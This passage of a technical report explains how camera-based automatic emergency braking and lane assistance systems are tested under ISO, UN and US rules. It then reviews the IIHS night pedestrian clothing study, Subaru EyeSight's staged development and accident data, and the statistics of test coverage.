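Testers drive the car at a soft dummy or across a painted line and record what happens, because hardware checks can show that a camera works and points the right way but not that the car will stop in time. The track result depends on the camera, software, brakes and tyres together, so a pass does not show which of them came closest to failing.

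Eight standards and regulations cover most of the functions that a stereo camera supports.

| Document | Function | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17361 | Lane departure warning | The warning comes near the line, and not while the car is well inside its lane |
| UN Regulation 130 | Lane departure warning in lorries and buses | The warning comes before a wheel is too far over the line |
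| ISO 11270 | Lane keeping assistance | The system limits how far the car strays, without steering too sharply |
| UN Regulation 79 | Steering, including lane keeping | The car follows a marked curve without crossing a line |
| ISO 15623 | Forward collision warning | The warning comes in time and concerns the vehicle in the car's own lane |
| ISO 22839 | Forward collision mitigation | The car warns and then brakes to reduce the impact speed |
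| UN Regulation 131 | AEB in lorries and buses | The vehicle avoids a target or slows enough before hitting it |
| UN Regulation 152 | AEB in cars and vans | The same, with limits on the impact speed |

The ISO standards are voluntary, while the UN regulations are a condition of type approval in countries that make them compulsory. All eight set performance requirements for the function and leave the choice of sensor to the manufacturer.

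A test open to any type of sensor needs a dummy that every type will detect as a car. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), an early rule for lorries and buses, allowed a soft target if it resembled a mass-produced saloon in the characteristics that the sensor under test detects. For radar, the target must reflect the signal as a car would, and for stereo matching it must have the size and shape of a car and enough texture. For a trained detector, it must have whatever characteristics the network learned from pictures of cars, which nobody has listed.

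### A lane test step by step

The lane departure test in Regulation 130 takes place on a flat, dry track. The tester drives down the middle of a marked lane at 65 km/h (±3 km/h) until the vehicle is running steadily, then lets it drift sideways at 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second until it crosses the marking. The warning must come before the outside of the front tyre is 0.3 metres beyond the outer edge of the marking. The tester repeats this at a second drift speed, then does both runs again towards the other side.

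The tyre takes three seconds to cover those last 0.3 metres at the slowest drift and less than 0.4 seconds at the fastest. A system that recognises the line slightly late could pass the slow runs and fail the fast ones.

Regulation 79 requires tests of steering as well as warning. The tester lets go of the wheel on a marked curve sharp enough to need 80% to 90% of the manufacturer's declared maximum sideways acceleration. The car must stay between the lines. To prevent jerky steering, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³.

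Lane markings differ between countries, and Regulation 130 lists the recognised types in an annex. The tester paints only one of them, and the manufacturer provides documents showing that the system would recognise the rest. Documents are reasonable evidence for software like EyeSight's, which scans for a dark-white-dark pattern, because an engineer can compare each country's stripe width with the limits in the code. A trained lane detector has no such limits, so its maker would need test images of every type of marking.

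### Regulation 152 in Japan and today

Japan proposed the work that led to Regulation 152 and wrote the result into its national rules on 31 January 2020. According to MLIT, a passenger car must avoid a collision in three tests:

- The test car approaches a stationary car at 40 km/h.
- The test car approaches a car travelling at 20 km/h, at a speed of 60 km/h.
- The test car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a child dummy, 115 cm tall and equivalent to a six-year-old, crosses at 5 km/h.

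Japan's small "kei" trucks take each test 10 km/h slower. The rule has applied since November 2021 to new Japanese models and since December 2025 to models already in production, but kei trucks already in production have until September 2027. For imported cars, the dates are July 2024 for new models and July 2026 for existing ones.

The first test works like this:

1. The testers place a soft car-shaped target in the middle of a straight, dry lane.
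2. The driver approaches at a steady 40 km/h, lined up with the target to within 0.2 metres. The measured part of the run starts at least four seconds before impact, or about 44 metres away, and from then on the driver does not react.
3. The car warns the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. In that time it travels 9 metres.
4. The car brakes. At the minimum demand of 5 m/s² it needs 12 metres to stop, so it would have to warn the driver at least 21 metres from the target. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs only 7 metres and can wait until 16.
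5. The car passes if it does not touch the target.

In the child test, the dummy starts walking four seconds before the car would hit it. The car is then 33 metres away, and the dummy has 5.6 metres to go. The warning may come as late as the start of braking, because a child who steps out gives the system less time.

The current version is stricter in some ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a history of the amendments, lists tougher pedestrian tests, tests with bicycles and new rules on the number of runs. Testers now run each test twice. If the car fails one run, they may run the test a third time, and the car must pass that run. Failures may not exceed 10% of all car-to-car runs or 10% of all pedestrian runs, and the manufacturer must work with the technical service to analyse the cause of each failure.

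UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish edition that the European Union published in its Official Journal, gives the text in force since September 2023. A passenger car must avoid hitting another car at closing speeds of up to 40 km/h when fully loaded and 42 km/h when nearly empty. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, it may still hit the other car at up to 35 km/h. The 0.8-second warning is now compulsory only at closing speeds too high for the car to avoid the collision.

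These limits apply in good conditions. The light must be at least 1,000 lux, about as bright as a dull overcast day, without extreme glare. There must be no heavy rain, dense fog, snow or dirt that affects the sensors, and the target must be an ordinary car, clearly separated from other objects. Outside these conditions, the system must not switch itself off or change its behaviour without good reason. The manufacturer must demonstrate this, and the technical service may then run its own tests in other conditions.

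Darkness is the most obvious gap, and a UN working group began to address it in April 2026. The group is also tasked with addressing higher avoidance speeds and false activations, and its text is due in September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*. One of its documents describes night tests in which an adult dummy crosses at 5 km/h, with and without lights, in front of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs). The revision of Regulation 131, which covers heavy vehicles, aims for lorries to avoid pedestrians at speeds comparable to those for cars, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas*.

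### The American standard and consumer ratings

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, is much more demanding, but carmakers do not have to comply with it yet. NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires a car to avoid touching a car ahead at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark.

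Several manufacturers and suppliers asked NHTSA to allow repeat attempts, such as by requiring five passes out of seven. NHTSA refused, saying a mature system should pass every time in conditions easier than those on a real road. Its own tests of six 2023 models suggest this is hard. The best car avoided contact at least once in every car-to-car test, but in only two of five attempts in the hardest one.

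The rule was to apply from September 2029. NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, issued on 24 November 2026. It reported that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described the rule's future as uncertain and reported that a lawsuit over it had been on hold since February 2025.

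Consumer ratings have changed faster than the law. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, helped arrange a voluntary pledge by 20 carmakers to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. The pledge's requirements were modest. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 16 km/h in one of two tests, at 19 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both.

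IIHS then made its ratings harder. It introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a night version. In 2024 it replaced its car-to-car test with a faster one that also uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Among pedestrian systems on 2023 models, 33 of the 194 that IIHS had rated by day avoided the dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of the 114 rated at night avoided it in every night test.

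The US government's ratings have been slower to cover these functions. NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking and lane keeping to its ratings until the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian crash test procedures (Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025)).

NHTSA observed from its rating programme that manufacturers build systems to meet whatever thresholds it sets. This is why ratings improve cars, but it also means that engineers have worked hardest on the published test conditions, so a car's score probably overstates how well it does under other conditions.

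### Testing for false activations

A car that braked for everything would pass every collision test, so the tests also need to include situations in which the car should not brake. FMVSS 127 has two such tests. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying flat in its lane, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 mm thick. In the other, the car passes between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart in the adjacent lanes. In both tests, the system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s².

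NHTSA includes the steel plate because it considers the plate a known challenge for some sensing technologies. Radar is probably one of them, since steel reflects it strongly. A stereo camera has little difficulty with the plate. With the 350 mm baseline and 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, and the camera 1.3 metres up, the top of the plate differs from the road by about a third of a pixel in disparity at 20 metres, so the software would normally treat it as road. A trained detector might be more likely to trigger braking for a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a bus, which neither test includes.

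Regulation 152 takes a broader approach, requiring the manufacturer to show in a design assessment that the system avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The assessment covers listed scenarios, including curved roads and turns. In a typical case, a car parked on the outside of a bend is straight ahead of the camera, but the road curves past it.

NHTSA describes its two false activation tests as "by no means comprehensive". A run over the plate covers perhaps 100 metres of road, so a car that braked for no reason once every 10,000 km would do so in about one run in 100,000 and would almost certainly pass. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, objected that a maker could program a car to pass any specific false activation test. NHTSA replied that it could not test every situation and that the two tests would at least stop old problems from returning.

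NHTSA considered two alternatives. Manufacturers could have kept documents showing that they had followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to prevent false activations, or cars could have recorded data whenever AEB reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen pointed out that judging whether the braking was justified usually requires the camera images, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA adopted neither alternative, though it can still demand such records when it investigates a defect.

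False activations also limit how strict the collision tests can be. To avoid contact at higher speeds, a car has to brake earlier, when the danger is less certain and the driver may still steer away. Honda told NHTSA that the proposed high-speed tests would force current systems to brake when their recognition is much less reliable. The representative of the carmakers' international association gave a similar warning about wider tests when the UN set up its new working group (GlobalAutoRegs). NHTSA expects well-designed systems to avoid the problem, but it asks for data on it in its 2026 proposal.

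### The IIHS clothing study

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) changed the test dummy's clothes, which are normally plain. They tested three 2023 small SUVs for IIHS, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h at night while an adult dummy crossed from the near side or the far side. If the car did not brake, it hit the dummy a quarter of the way across the car's front.

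The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. The crossing had no street lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US highway authority recommends. The two directions, four outfits and three lighting levels made 24 conditions, all with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams, black clothes and no street lighting.

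| Car | Trials | Trials with a collision | Average speed reduction | Response to reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% | None |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% | None |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% | Avoided the dummy in all trials but one |

Of the 167 trials, 59% ended in a collision. The Forester's only collision was with the dummy in reflective strips at 10 lux. The Honda never slowed for the dummy in reflective strips or the reflective jacket. On low beams, it reacted only when the dummy wore plain black or white clothes and there was street lighting. High beams helped the Honda and the Mazda detect the dummy in black.

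The study covers only three cars and does not show that stereo geometry caused the difference between the Forester and the other two. The Forester is the only one with a stereo camera, and geometry could have helped because a dummy with glowing strips is still an upright object at a measurable distance, even if it no longer looks like a person. But the Forester also differs in its headlights, camera sensitivity, software and any training data behind that software, and each of these could account for a large difference at night. Two of the cars, presumably the Honda and the Mazda, also had radar, so a second sensor did not prevent their poor results.

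Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form, but they say the reason is unclear. To investigate, testers could put the same strips on an upright board that does not resemble a person, then check each car's system data to see whether it detected an obstacle and how it classified it. If the Forester measured the board's position and braked, while the other cars recorded nothing there, the geometric explanation would be much more convincing.

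### When a few passes support a wider conclusion

No test programme can try every speed, so testers rely on physics to fill the gaps. Suppose a car brakes at a constant deceleration a, starting t seconds before it would hit the obstacle. At a closing speed v, it has a distance vt left and needs v²/(2a) to stop. It therefore stops in time if:

v ≤ 2at

Above that speed, the car hits the obstacle at √(v² − 2avt). If t = 0.6 seconds and a = 9 m/s², a deceleration the regulation's dry test road must normally allow, the car avoids the obstacle at speeds up to 39 km/h. It hits the obstacle at about 17, 24 and 36 km/h from initial speeds of 45, 50 and 60 km/h, compared with Regulation 152's limits of 15, 25 and 35 km/h.

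Two numbers, which testers can estimate from a few runs, thus nearly reproduce much of the regulation's table. The formula also shows that higher speeds are harder. A car that stops from 40 km/h should stop from 30 on the same road, so testers can concentrate on the highest speeds. A similar assumption underlies Regulation 152's use of the same limits for stationary and moving cars at a given closing speed.

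This reasoning has exceptions, but an engineer can often predict them before any track test. Many radar systems have ignored stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so passing a test against a moving car did not guarantee passing one against a parked car. Slow approaches can also be harder than fast ones when the target crosses the road. A cyclist crossing at 15 km/h on a collision course with a car stays about 21° to the side of the camera's axis if the car is moving at 40 km/h, and 27° if it is moving at 30 km/h. Bosch's stereo camera has a 50° field of view, which covers only 25° to each side, so it would miss the cyclist until very late in the slower case.

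There is no comparable formula for clothing. The table shows how much speed the Mazda lost on low beams with each outfit. The speed lost with white clothes varied little across the three lighting levels, and the table gives the average.

| Outfit | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
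| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda did best with black clothes. A tester who assumed that brighter clothes are easier to see might have tested only black, as the hardest case. The results for black and white clothes also would not have predicted the total failure with strips, which cover only a small part of the same black clothes. Unless testers know which outfits are harder to detect, they cannot choose a worst case, and a pass with one outfit is little evidence of how the car will do with others.

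Clothing affects a stereo camera's distance measurement only by changing how well the two images can be matched. A tester can measure the contrast in the image and lower it until matching fails. Clothing may also affect whether the car brakes, because the software classifies the object as well as measuring its distance, so cars with stereo cameras still need tests with varied clothing.

An unreliable car can also pass by chance. Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition after two consecutive runs in which the car lost nearly all its speed. The Forester's 53 trials over 26 conditions were therefore two runs in every condition but one, which had three. A car that hits the dummy in 30% of approaches has a 49% chance of passing twice in a row. Under the repeat rule in Regulation 152, a car that fails one run in five gets the two passes it needs in a single test about 90% of the time, though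 the 10% limit on failures makes it less likely to pass the whole set.

When only the speed changes, testers can pool the small numbers of runs, because a pass at 60 km/h is also evidence that the car would pass at 50 km/h. They have much less reason to pool runs with different clothing, so each outfit needs enough runs of its own.

Manufacturers can fairly reply that they judge a trained detector on large collections of images showing people in all kinds of clothes, and use the track test only to confirm that detection leads to braking. This is sensible, but the approval tests and ratings described here consist mainly of track runs with a few standard dummies. Anyone who relies on those results therefore has to trust the manufacturers' image tests.

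### Random and more varied tests

Random selection can solve part of this problem. If testers draw each run's outfit, lighting, background and speed at random from a defined population, they no longer need a formula that links one condition to another. After 59 runs without a collision, they can be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than 5% of cases in that population. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a collision. If testers make the draw after the manufacturer has fixed the software, engineers cannot tune the car to the chosen conditions.

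But the result is an average and can hide a group the car always misses. Suppose 1% of pedestrians wear reflective strips and the car never reacts to those pedestrians. In 59 random runs, there is a 55% chance that no dummy wears strips, in which case the car may pass with a perfect score. Testers can reduce this risk by reserving a fixed number of runs for groups such as road workers, whose clothing has similar strips.

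Failures may also depend on combinations of conditions, as Mallak and Maalouf found for season and time of day. Ten outfits, five lighting levels, five backgrounds, five speeds and two crossing directions make 2,500 combinations, but about 50 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once. These runs would reveal a failure that always occurs with a particular pair, such as reflective strips against a dark hedge. They might not reveal one that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, or only some of the time.

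Existing rules allow some variation in the tests. Under FMVSS 127, NHTSA can choose test speeds within set ranges, and technical services can test outside the conditions listed in Regulation 152. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing, partly because a standard dummy may encourage software that recognises little else.

Defining the population is harder for clothing than for speed. In a British study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers compared 287 real collisions with the scenarios in Regulation 152. Pedestrian and cyclist collisions differed from the tests most often in where on the front of the car the person was hit, while car-to-car collisions differed most often in road layout. Speed and light also needed review. The nine characteristics the researchers scored did not include the pedestrian's clothing. To choose outfits in realistic proportions,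 testers would need another source, such as photographs taken at ordinary crossings.

The other limit is time. Kidd and Spivey needed 167 trials to test four outfits on three cars, and 299 runs for each new version of the software would occupy a test track for a long time. Simulation could replace most of those runs if a simulated reflective strip affects the detector the same way a real one does in a headlight beam. Checking that would itself require track runs with many different materials.

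## Release in stages and the evidence from the road

A few hundred track runs cannot reveal a failure that happens once in a million kilometres. Customers' cars cover that distance quickly, so the largest body of evidence about stereo cameras comes from ordinary roads. Subaru gathered this evidence over two decades as it gave its cameras more control of the car in stages, with the driver responsible throughout.

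### From warnings to hands-off driving

The table combines Katsumi's history of the project with the timeline in Subaru's *交通事故ゼロの未来を見つめて* (2023), a customer magazine feature. Subaru began researching stereo cameras for driver assistance in 1989.

| Year | Sensors | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Stereo camera | Warn of a short gap, a lane departure or a sharp bend, and hold a gap by adjusting the throttle |
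| 2003 | Stereo camera and millimetre-wave radar | Hold a gap on motorways, at 40 km/h and above |
| 2006 | Laser radar only | Hold a gap at any speed |
| 2008 | Stereo camera only | Brake to reduce the speed of an impact |
| 2010 | Stereo camera only | Brake to a full stop if the speed difference is 30 km/h or less |
| 2014 | Colour stereo camera with a field about 40% larger | Steer to stay in the lane |
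| 2020 | Wider stereo camera and four radars, with satellite positioning and detailed maps on some cars | Let the driver take both hands off the wheel in motorway traffic jams |

Caution was only one reason for this order. The 2003 system cost 300,000 to 500,000 yen and sold badly, and in 2005 the company cut the project's budget to a tenth. The engineers then dropped the radar and concentrated on collisions at town speeds, where a stereo camera measures distance well. The laser product of 2006 was a stopgap while they worked. The 2008 system, the first called EyeSight, cost 100,000 yen.

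Subaru also changed the sensors. It added radar, removed it and later restored it, and in 2022 it added a wide-angle single camera to help at junctions. The period from 2008 to 2020 is therefore the best record of what a stereo camera can do alone, and the hands-off function of 2020 provides little evidence of this.

### What the Japanese guidelines allowed

Japan at first kept automatic braking from preventing collisions by restricting when the brakes could start. The restriction came from the Advanced Safety Vehicle programme, in which the transport ministry (MLIT), car makers (including the maker of Subaru) and academics agreed guidelines for new technology. According to MLIT's 2006 report on the programme, the guideline of December 2002 allowed a car to brake by itself only once neither braking nor steering could physically avoid the collision.

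Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². Braking can prevent the collision until about 1.04 seconds before impact. Steering can prevent it until about 0.6 seconds before impact, according to the ministry's figure for passenger cars, which assumes that the two cars overlap by 40% of the car's width. The guideline required the system to wait until the later of these two moments. The brakes would therefore come on 10 metres from the stationary car, and the moving car would hit it at 39 km/h.

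The ministry's reason was a fear that drivers who knew the car would stop for them would neglect to brake. Some members of the programme argued that the public would more readily accept a system that did more to reduce injuries, but the group prioritised avoiding this over-trust. By June 2005, three makers had fitted such brakes to 12 models.

The programme then measured when drivers normally react. On a test track, the Japan Automobile Research Institute asked drivers to approach an obstacle and avoid it at the last moment they would find acceptable. At 60 km/h, the driver who braked latest for a stationary obstacle did so 2.06 seconds before they would have hit it. The driver who steered latest around an obstacle that overlapped the car by 40% did so with 1.47 seconds left. A revised guideline of December 2005 therefore allowed automatic braking from 1.4 seconds before impact at most speeds,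 because an attentive driver would already have acted by then.

The extra time created a new difficulty because it was enough to prevent most collisions. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 1.4 seconds before impact can stop from about 80 km/h. The revised guideline therefore required makers to design the braking during that time so that drivers would not trust it too much, but it gave no figure. The ministry accepted that a car might sometimes stop in time, provided the driver could easily see why, for example because the road went uphill.

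Subaru released its 2008 system under these terms. Hitachi's *新世代ステレオカメラ* (2008) describes a test in which a car drove at a stack of sponge cubes, slowed sharply and touched it lightly. Project leader Eiji Shibata said the system could cut an impact speed of 40 km/h to 10 km/h, which reduces the energy to a sixteenth. Katsumi reports that in early 2007 Subaru's directors had already watched a video of a car stopping for an obstacle by itself, but that the company did not advertise a stopping function in 2008 because officials were worried about over-trust.

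Another of the institute's experiments suggested that harder braking could keep drivers from relying on the system. Drivers approached a polystyrene obstacle at 60 km/h in a car that would brake for them. They relied on it at least 40% of the time when it braked at an average of 0.4 g or less, but never when it braked at a constant 0.6 g or more, presumably because braking that hard was so unpleasant.

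MLIT's 2011 report shows that the programme came to accept braking that prevents a collision, provided it is late and hard. Under the guideline approved in November 2010, a passenger car must brake at 6 m/s² or more and reach that level quickly. The programme thought drivers would not come to depend on such braking. Subaru had launched its full-stop system in May 2010, before the approval but after the programme agreed in March to study such systems. Japan, which once discouraged automatic stops, now requires them under a 2020 rule that cars must avoid a collision in set tests.

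The same caution applied to cruise control. The 2006 report allows a system to follow the car ahead to a standstill and hold the brakes, but requires the driver to set off again. One of the programme's general principles is that support should not go too far beyond existing technology, so release in stages was deliberate policy in Japan as well as commercial habit.

### How late braking and a responsible driver helped the sensor

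Late braking made the camera's task easier because the obstacle was close by the time the distance mattered. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes 1.4 seconds before impact is 23 metres from the obstacle. With the 350 mm baseline and the other assumptions used earlier, the random error in the measured distance is about 0.4 metres. To stop in time by braking gently at 2 m/s², as a careful driver might, the car would have to start braking 69 metres away, where the error is 3.4 metres. Waiting also gave the software more images to average and the driver time to steer away from an obstacle that had only seemed to be in the path.

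The driver made an even larger difference to how many obstacles the system could miss. Suppose a driver fails to react to one stationary car in 1,000, and the system misses one in ten. If the two failures are independent, the vehicle hits one in 10,000, which is 90% fewer collisions than with the driver alone. Without a driver, a vehicle with the same system would hit one in ten, and the system's miss rate would have to be 1,000 times lower to match the driver and system together.

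These invented figures also illustrate how much the ministry's worry could matter. If drivers paid less attention because of the system and failed twice as often, the car would still hit only one obstacle in 5,000, though half of those collisions would be due to the reduced attention. Drivers would have to fail ten times as often to cancel the system's benefit. The assumption that the driver and the camera fail independently is weaker, since fog and darkness make obstacles harder for both to see.

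A driver offers much less protection against false activation than against a missed obstacle. Under the Japanese guidelines, once the system determines that a collision is unavoidable, it brakes regardless of what the driver does with the pedals, and switching it off does not release the brakes. If the obstacle does not exist, the driver can only wait for the software to correct the error. Subaru could therefore sell a system that missed some obstacles, provided it almost never detected ones that weren't there.

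### Road testing before release

Reducing false detections took up much of the development work. Shibata told Hitachi that a system which stopped for guard rails, or for cars it was not going to hit, would be useless. The priority was to determine correctly whether a collision was coming, and only then to brake as early as possible. Joint development began in 2004 and took three and a half years. Tatsuhiko Monji, who led Hitachi's side, compared the work to building an extremely precise measuring instrument, and recalled that vibration and temperature changes considerably affected the cameras once they were in a car.

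For each prototype, the engineers reviewed every recording of their drives around Japan, corrected the software and removed electrical noise from the circuits, then repeated the process. When one engineer was stuck on a recognition problem, Shibata asked why a person could see the object and the camera could not. People often recognise an indistinct object from a few characteristic parts, and the software began to use the same method.

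Deciding when to stop testing was harder. Shibata told Katsumi that nobody knew how much testing would be enough, so the team listed every check it could think of and made sure that nothing on the list could end in a fatal failure. This criterion depends on how complete the list was. Neither account gives a distance driven or a rate of false activations, so an outsider cannot calculate from them how safe the system was when it went on sale.

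### Japanese accident data

Measuring the system's effect after cars are sold requires four numbers, as MLIT set out in 2011: how many cars have the system, how many do not, and how many accidents each group has. At that time, the national accident database could not separate the two groups.

Subaru's maker published such a comparison in *スバル アイサイト搭載車の事故件数調査結果について* (Fuji Heavy Industries, 2016), using data from Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis. It covered injury accidents involving cars sold in Japan in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and included only models available with the full-stop version of EyeSight. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

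| Accident type | With EyeSight (246,139 cars) | Without (48,085 cars) | Rates per 10,000 cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury accidents | 1,493 | 741 | 61 and 154 | −61% |
| With a pedestrian | 176 | 67 | 7 and 14 | −49% |
| Rear-end | 223 | 269 | 9 and 56 | −84% |
| All others | 1,094 | 405 | 44 and 84 | −47% |

Chance explains little of the reduction in accidents. If accidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 64% for the overall reduction and 81% to 86% for rear-end accidents. The interval for pedestrian accidents is wider, at 32% to 61%.

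Confounding is a much bigger problem. It arises when the two groups differ in something besides EyeSight that also affects accidents. Buyers who pay extra for a safety system may drive more carefully, and the company did not adjust for the driver, the distance driven or the place.

The rates are also per car sold, not per year on the road. According to Subaru's feature, the company sold about 100,000 cars with this version in its first three years and about 300,000 in five, so most were recent. If cars without it were older on average, they had more time to have accidents.

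The last row suggests that such differences were large. Cars with EyeSight had 47% fewer accidents of the remaining types, many of which a forward camera could do little to prevent. A rough correction is to assume that the equipped cars would have had 47% fewer accidents of every type even without EyeSight, and to divide out that difference. The reduction in rear-end accidents then falls from 84% to about 69% (interval 62% to 75%), and the reduction in pedestrian accidents falls from 49% to about 3% (interval 28% fewer to 32% more).

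This correction is probably too severe, since EyeSight may also have prevented some of the other accidents, for instance by warning drivers who drifted out of their lane. But the Japanese figures are convincing evidence only for rear-end accidents and leave the effect on pedestrians uncertain.

### American insurance claims

Better evidence about pedestrians comes from *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on pedestrian-related bodily injury liability claim frequencies* (2017), by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American body that analyses insurance data. The study compared Subarus of the same model and year with and without EyeSight. It counted claims per insured vehicle year, which accounts for newer cars having had less time to crash.

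Insurers do not record whether the injured person was on foot, so the institute looked for injury claims with no vehicle damage claim on the same day, because a car that hits a person is less likely to need repair than one that hits another car. It found 95 such claims in 280,364 insured years with EyeSight (0.34 per 1,000 years) and 564 in 1,067,454 insured years without it (0.53 per 1,000 years).

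A statistical model then adjusted for the state, traffic density, calendar year, the car's model and year, and the driver's age, sex, marital status and insurance risk class. The adjusted reduction was 35%, almost the same as the raw 36%. The 95% interval is wide, from 17% to 48%, because the equipped group had only 95 claims.

*Effect of Subaru EyeSight on Pedestrian-Related Bodily Injury Liability Claim Frequencies* (Wakeman, Moore and colleagues, 2019) lists the remaining weaknesses of the same analysis. People who choose an optional safety system may differ from other buyers in ways the model does not capture. The driver details are those of the car's main driver, who may not have been driving. The count leaves out pedestrian collisions that damaged the car, probably including some of the most severe. It also contains collisions in reverse, which EyeSight could not have prevented.

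Another result they report makes careful buyers a less likely explanation. In an earlier study by the institute, claims for damage to the insured driver's own car were only 1.1% lower with EyeSight. If its buyers were much safer drivers in general, that difference should have been larger.

The Japanese reduction of 49% and the American one of 35% may not disagree, because their intervals overlap. They also measure different outcomes, injury accidents per car sold in Japan and likely pedestrian claims per insured year in the United States, on different roads and partly with different versions of the system. The American estimate deserves more weight because of its adjustments.

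Neither study gives a separate result for cyclists, although Subaru says EyeSight has been designed to brake for them since 2008. The American claims include both cyclists and pedestrians, and the Japanese table most likely counts cyclists among accidents with vehicles. A system that worked well for pedestrians but not at all for cyclists could have produced either set of figures.

Both comparisons are also between a car with EyeSight and the same car without it, so they show that the whole function helped, including the warnings and the brakes, but not how much the stereo geometry contributed. An equally good learned system might have helped as much.

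### False activations, over-trust and recalls

Accident counts can miss unwanted braking, because most of it causes no injury. In a 2025 notice, MLIT credited automatic braking with reducing rear-end and similar accidents by about 60%, but warned that it can in rare cases activate when a collision is unlikely. The ministry advised drivers to wear seat belts, clean the windscreen in front of the camera, and press the brake calmly once the car has stopped so it does not roll away. It also advised truck drivers to tie down their loads.

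Complaints give some idea of how often people notice a problem. Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center (2018) reported receiving 142 enquiries about driver assistance devices since fiscal year 2012, 119 of them about automatic braking. In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, which combine a single camera with radar, after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. That is fewer than two complaints per 10,000 cars, but nobody knows how many drivers had the same experience and did not report it.

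In 2015, Subaru recalled about 72,000 cars in the United States because a faulty brake-light switch could disable the automatic braking in EyeSight, its stereo-camera system. The cameras themselves were not defective. A field record covers the whole system, from the cameras to the brakes, so a maker has to find out which part failed before it draws any conclusion about perception.

There is also some evidence of the over-trust the ministry had feared. MLIT counted 72 suspected cases in 2017 of drivers crashing after wrongly expecting the car to brake, 101 in 2018, and 80 in the first nine months of 2019. The number of cars with automatic braking was also growing, so the increase does not mean that drivers were becoming less careful. Given the size of the reduction in rear-end accidents, over-trust seems to have caused far fewer crashes than automatic braking prevented.

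### How far a fleet must drive

A record without failures supports only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails at random at an average rate of λ times per kilometre. The probability of no failures in N kilometres is:

P(0) = e^(−λN)

The 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

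λ < 3/N

To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once per 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer needs 30 million kilometres without a false activation. One false activation raises the requirement to about 47 million kilometres. The same reasoning gives the 59 failure-free track runs needed to show a failure rate below 5%.

A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need three years to cover the distance that the 246,139 cars in the Japanese study could cover in less than a week, if they averaged 8,000 km a year. This speed is the main advantage of evidence from customers' cars, but it comes with conditions.

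Someone has to record every failure. If drivers report one false activation in 100, then 30 million kilometres without a report show only that the rate is below one per 100,000 km. The bound also applies only to the mix of driving that produced it. If 1% of those kilometres were on wet roads at night, the bound for such driving rests on 300,000 km and is one per 100,000 km even with every failure reported. The system must also stay the same throughout, which is the hardest condition for learned perception to meet.

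### Supervised learned systems

Staged release still works when a trained detector replaces rule-based software, as long as a driver supervises, because the driver and the system can catch each other's misses with either kind of software. The maker can begin with warnings, move on to late braking, and give the system more authority as its road record grows.

Supervision also produces data. If a driver brakes hard for something the detector did not report, the car can save the images, and an engineer can check whether the detector missed a real obstacle. Subaru's engineers had to search for difficult conditions themselves, but a connected fleet can report them wherever it drives.

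However, evidence from one stage supports the next less well when the detector is learned. When Subaru moved from reducing impact speeds to stopping, the formula for distance error stayed the same, so measurements from the earlier cars were still some evidence about the later ones. A learned detector that has performed well in late braking at 20 metres may do worse on the smaller, fainter images of the same objects at 70 metres, and only tests at that distance can show how much worse. Each increase in the system's authority therefore needs new evidence from the range and conditions in which it will operate.

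### Without a driver

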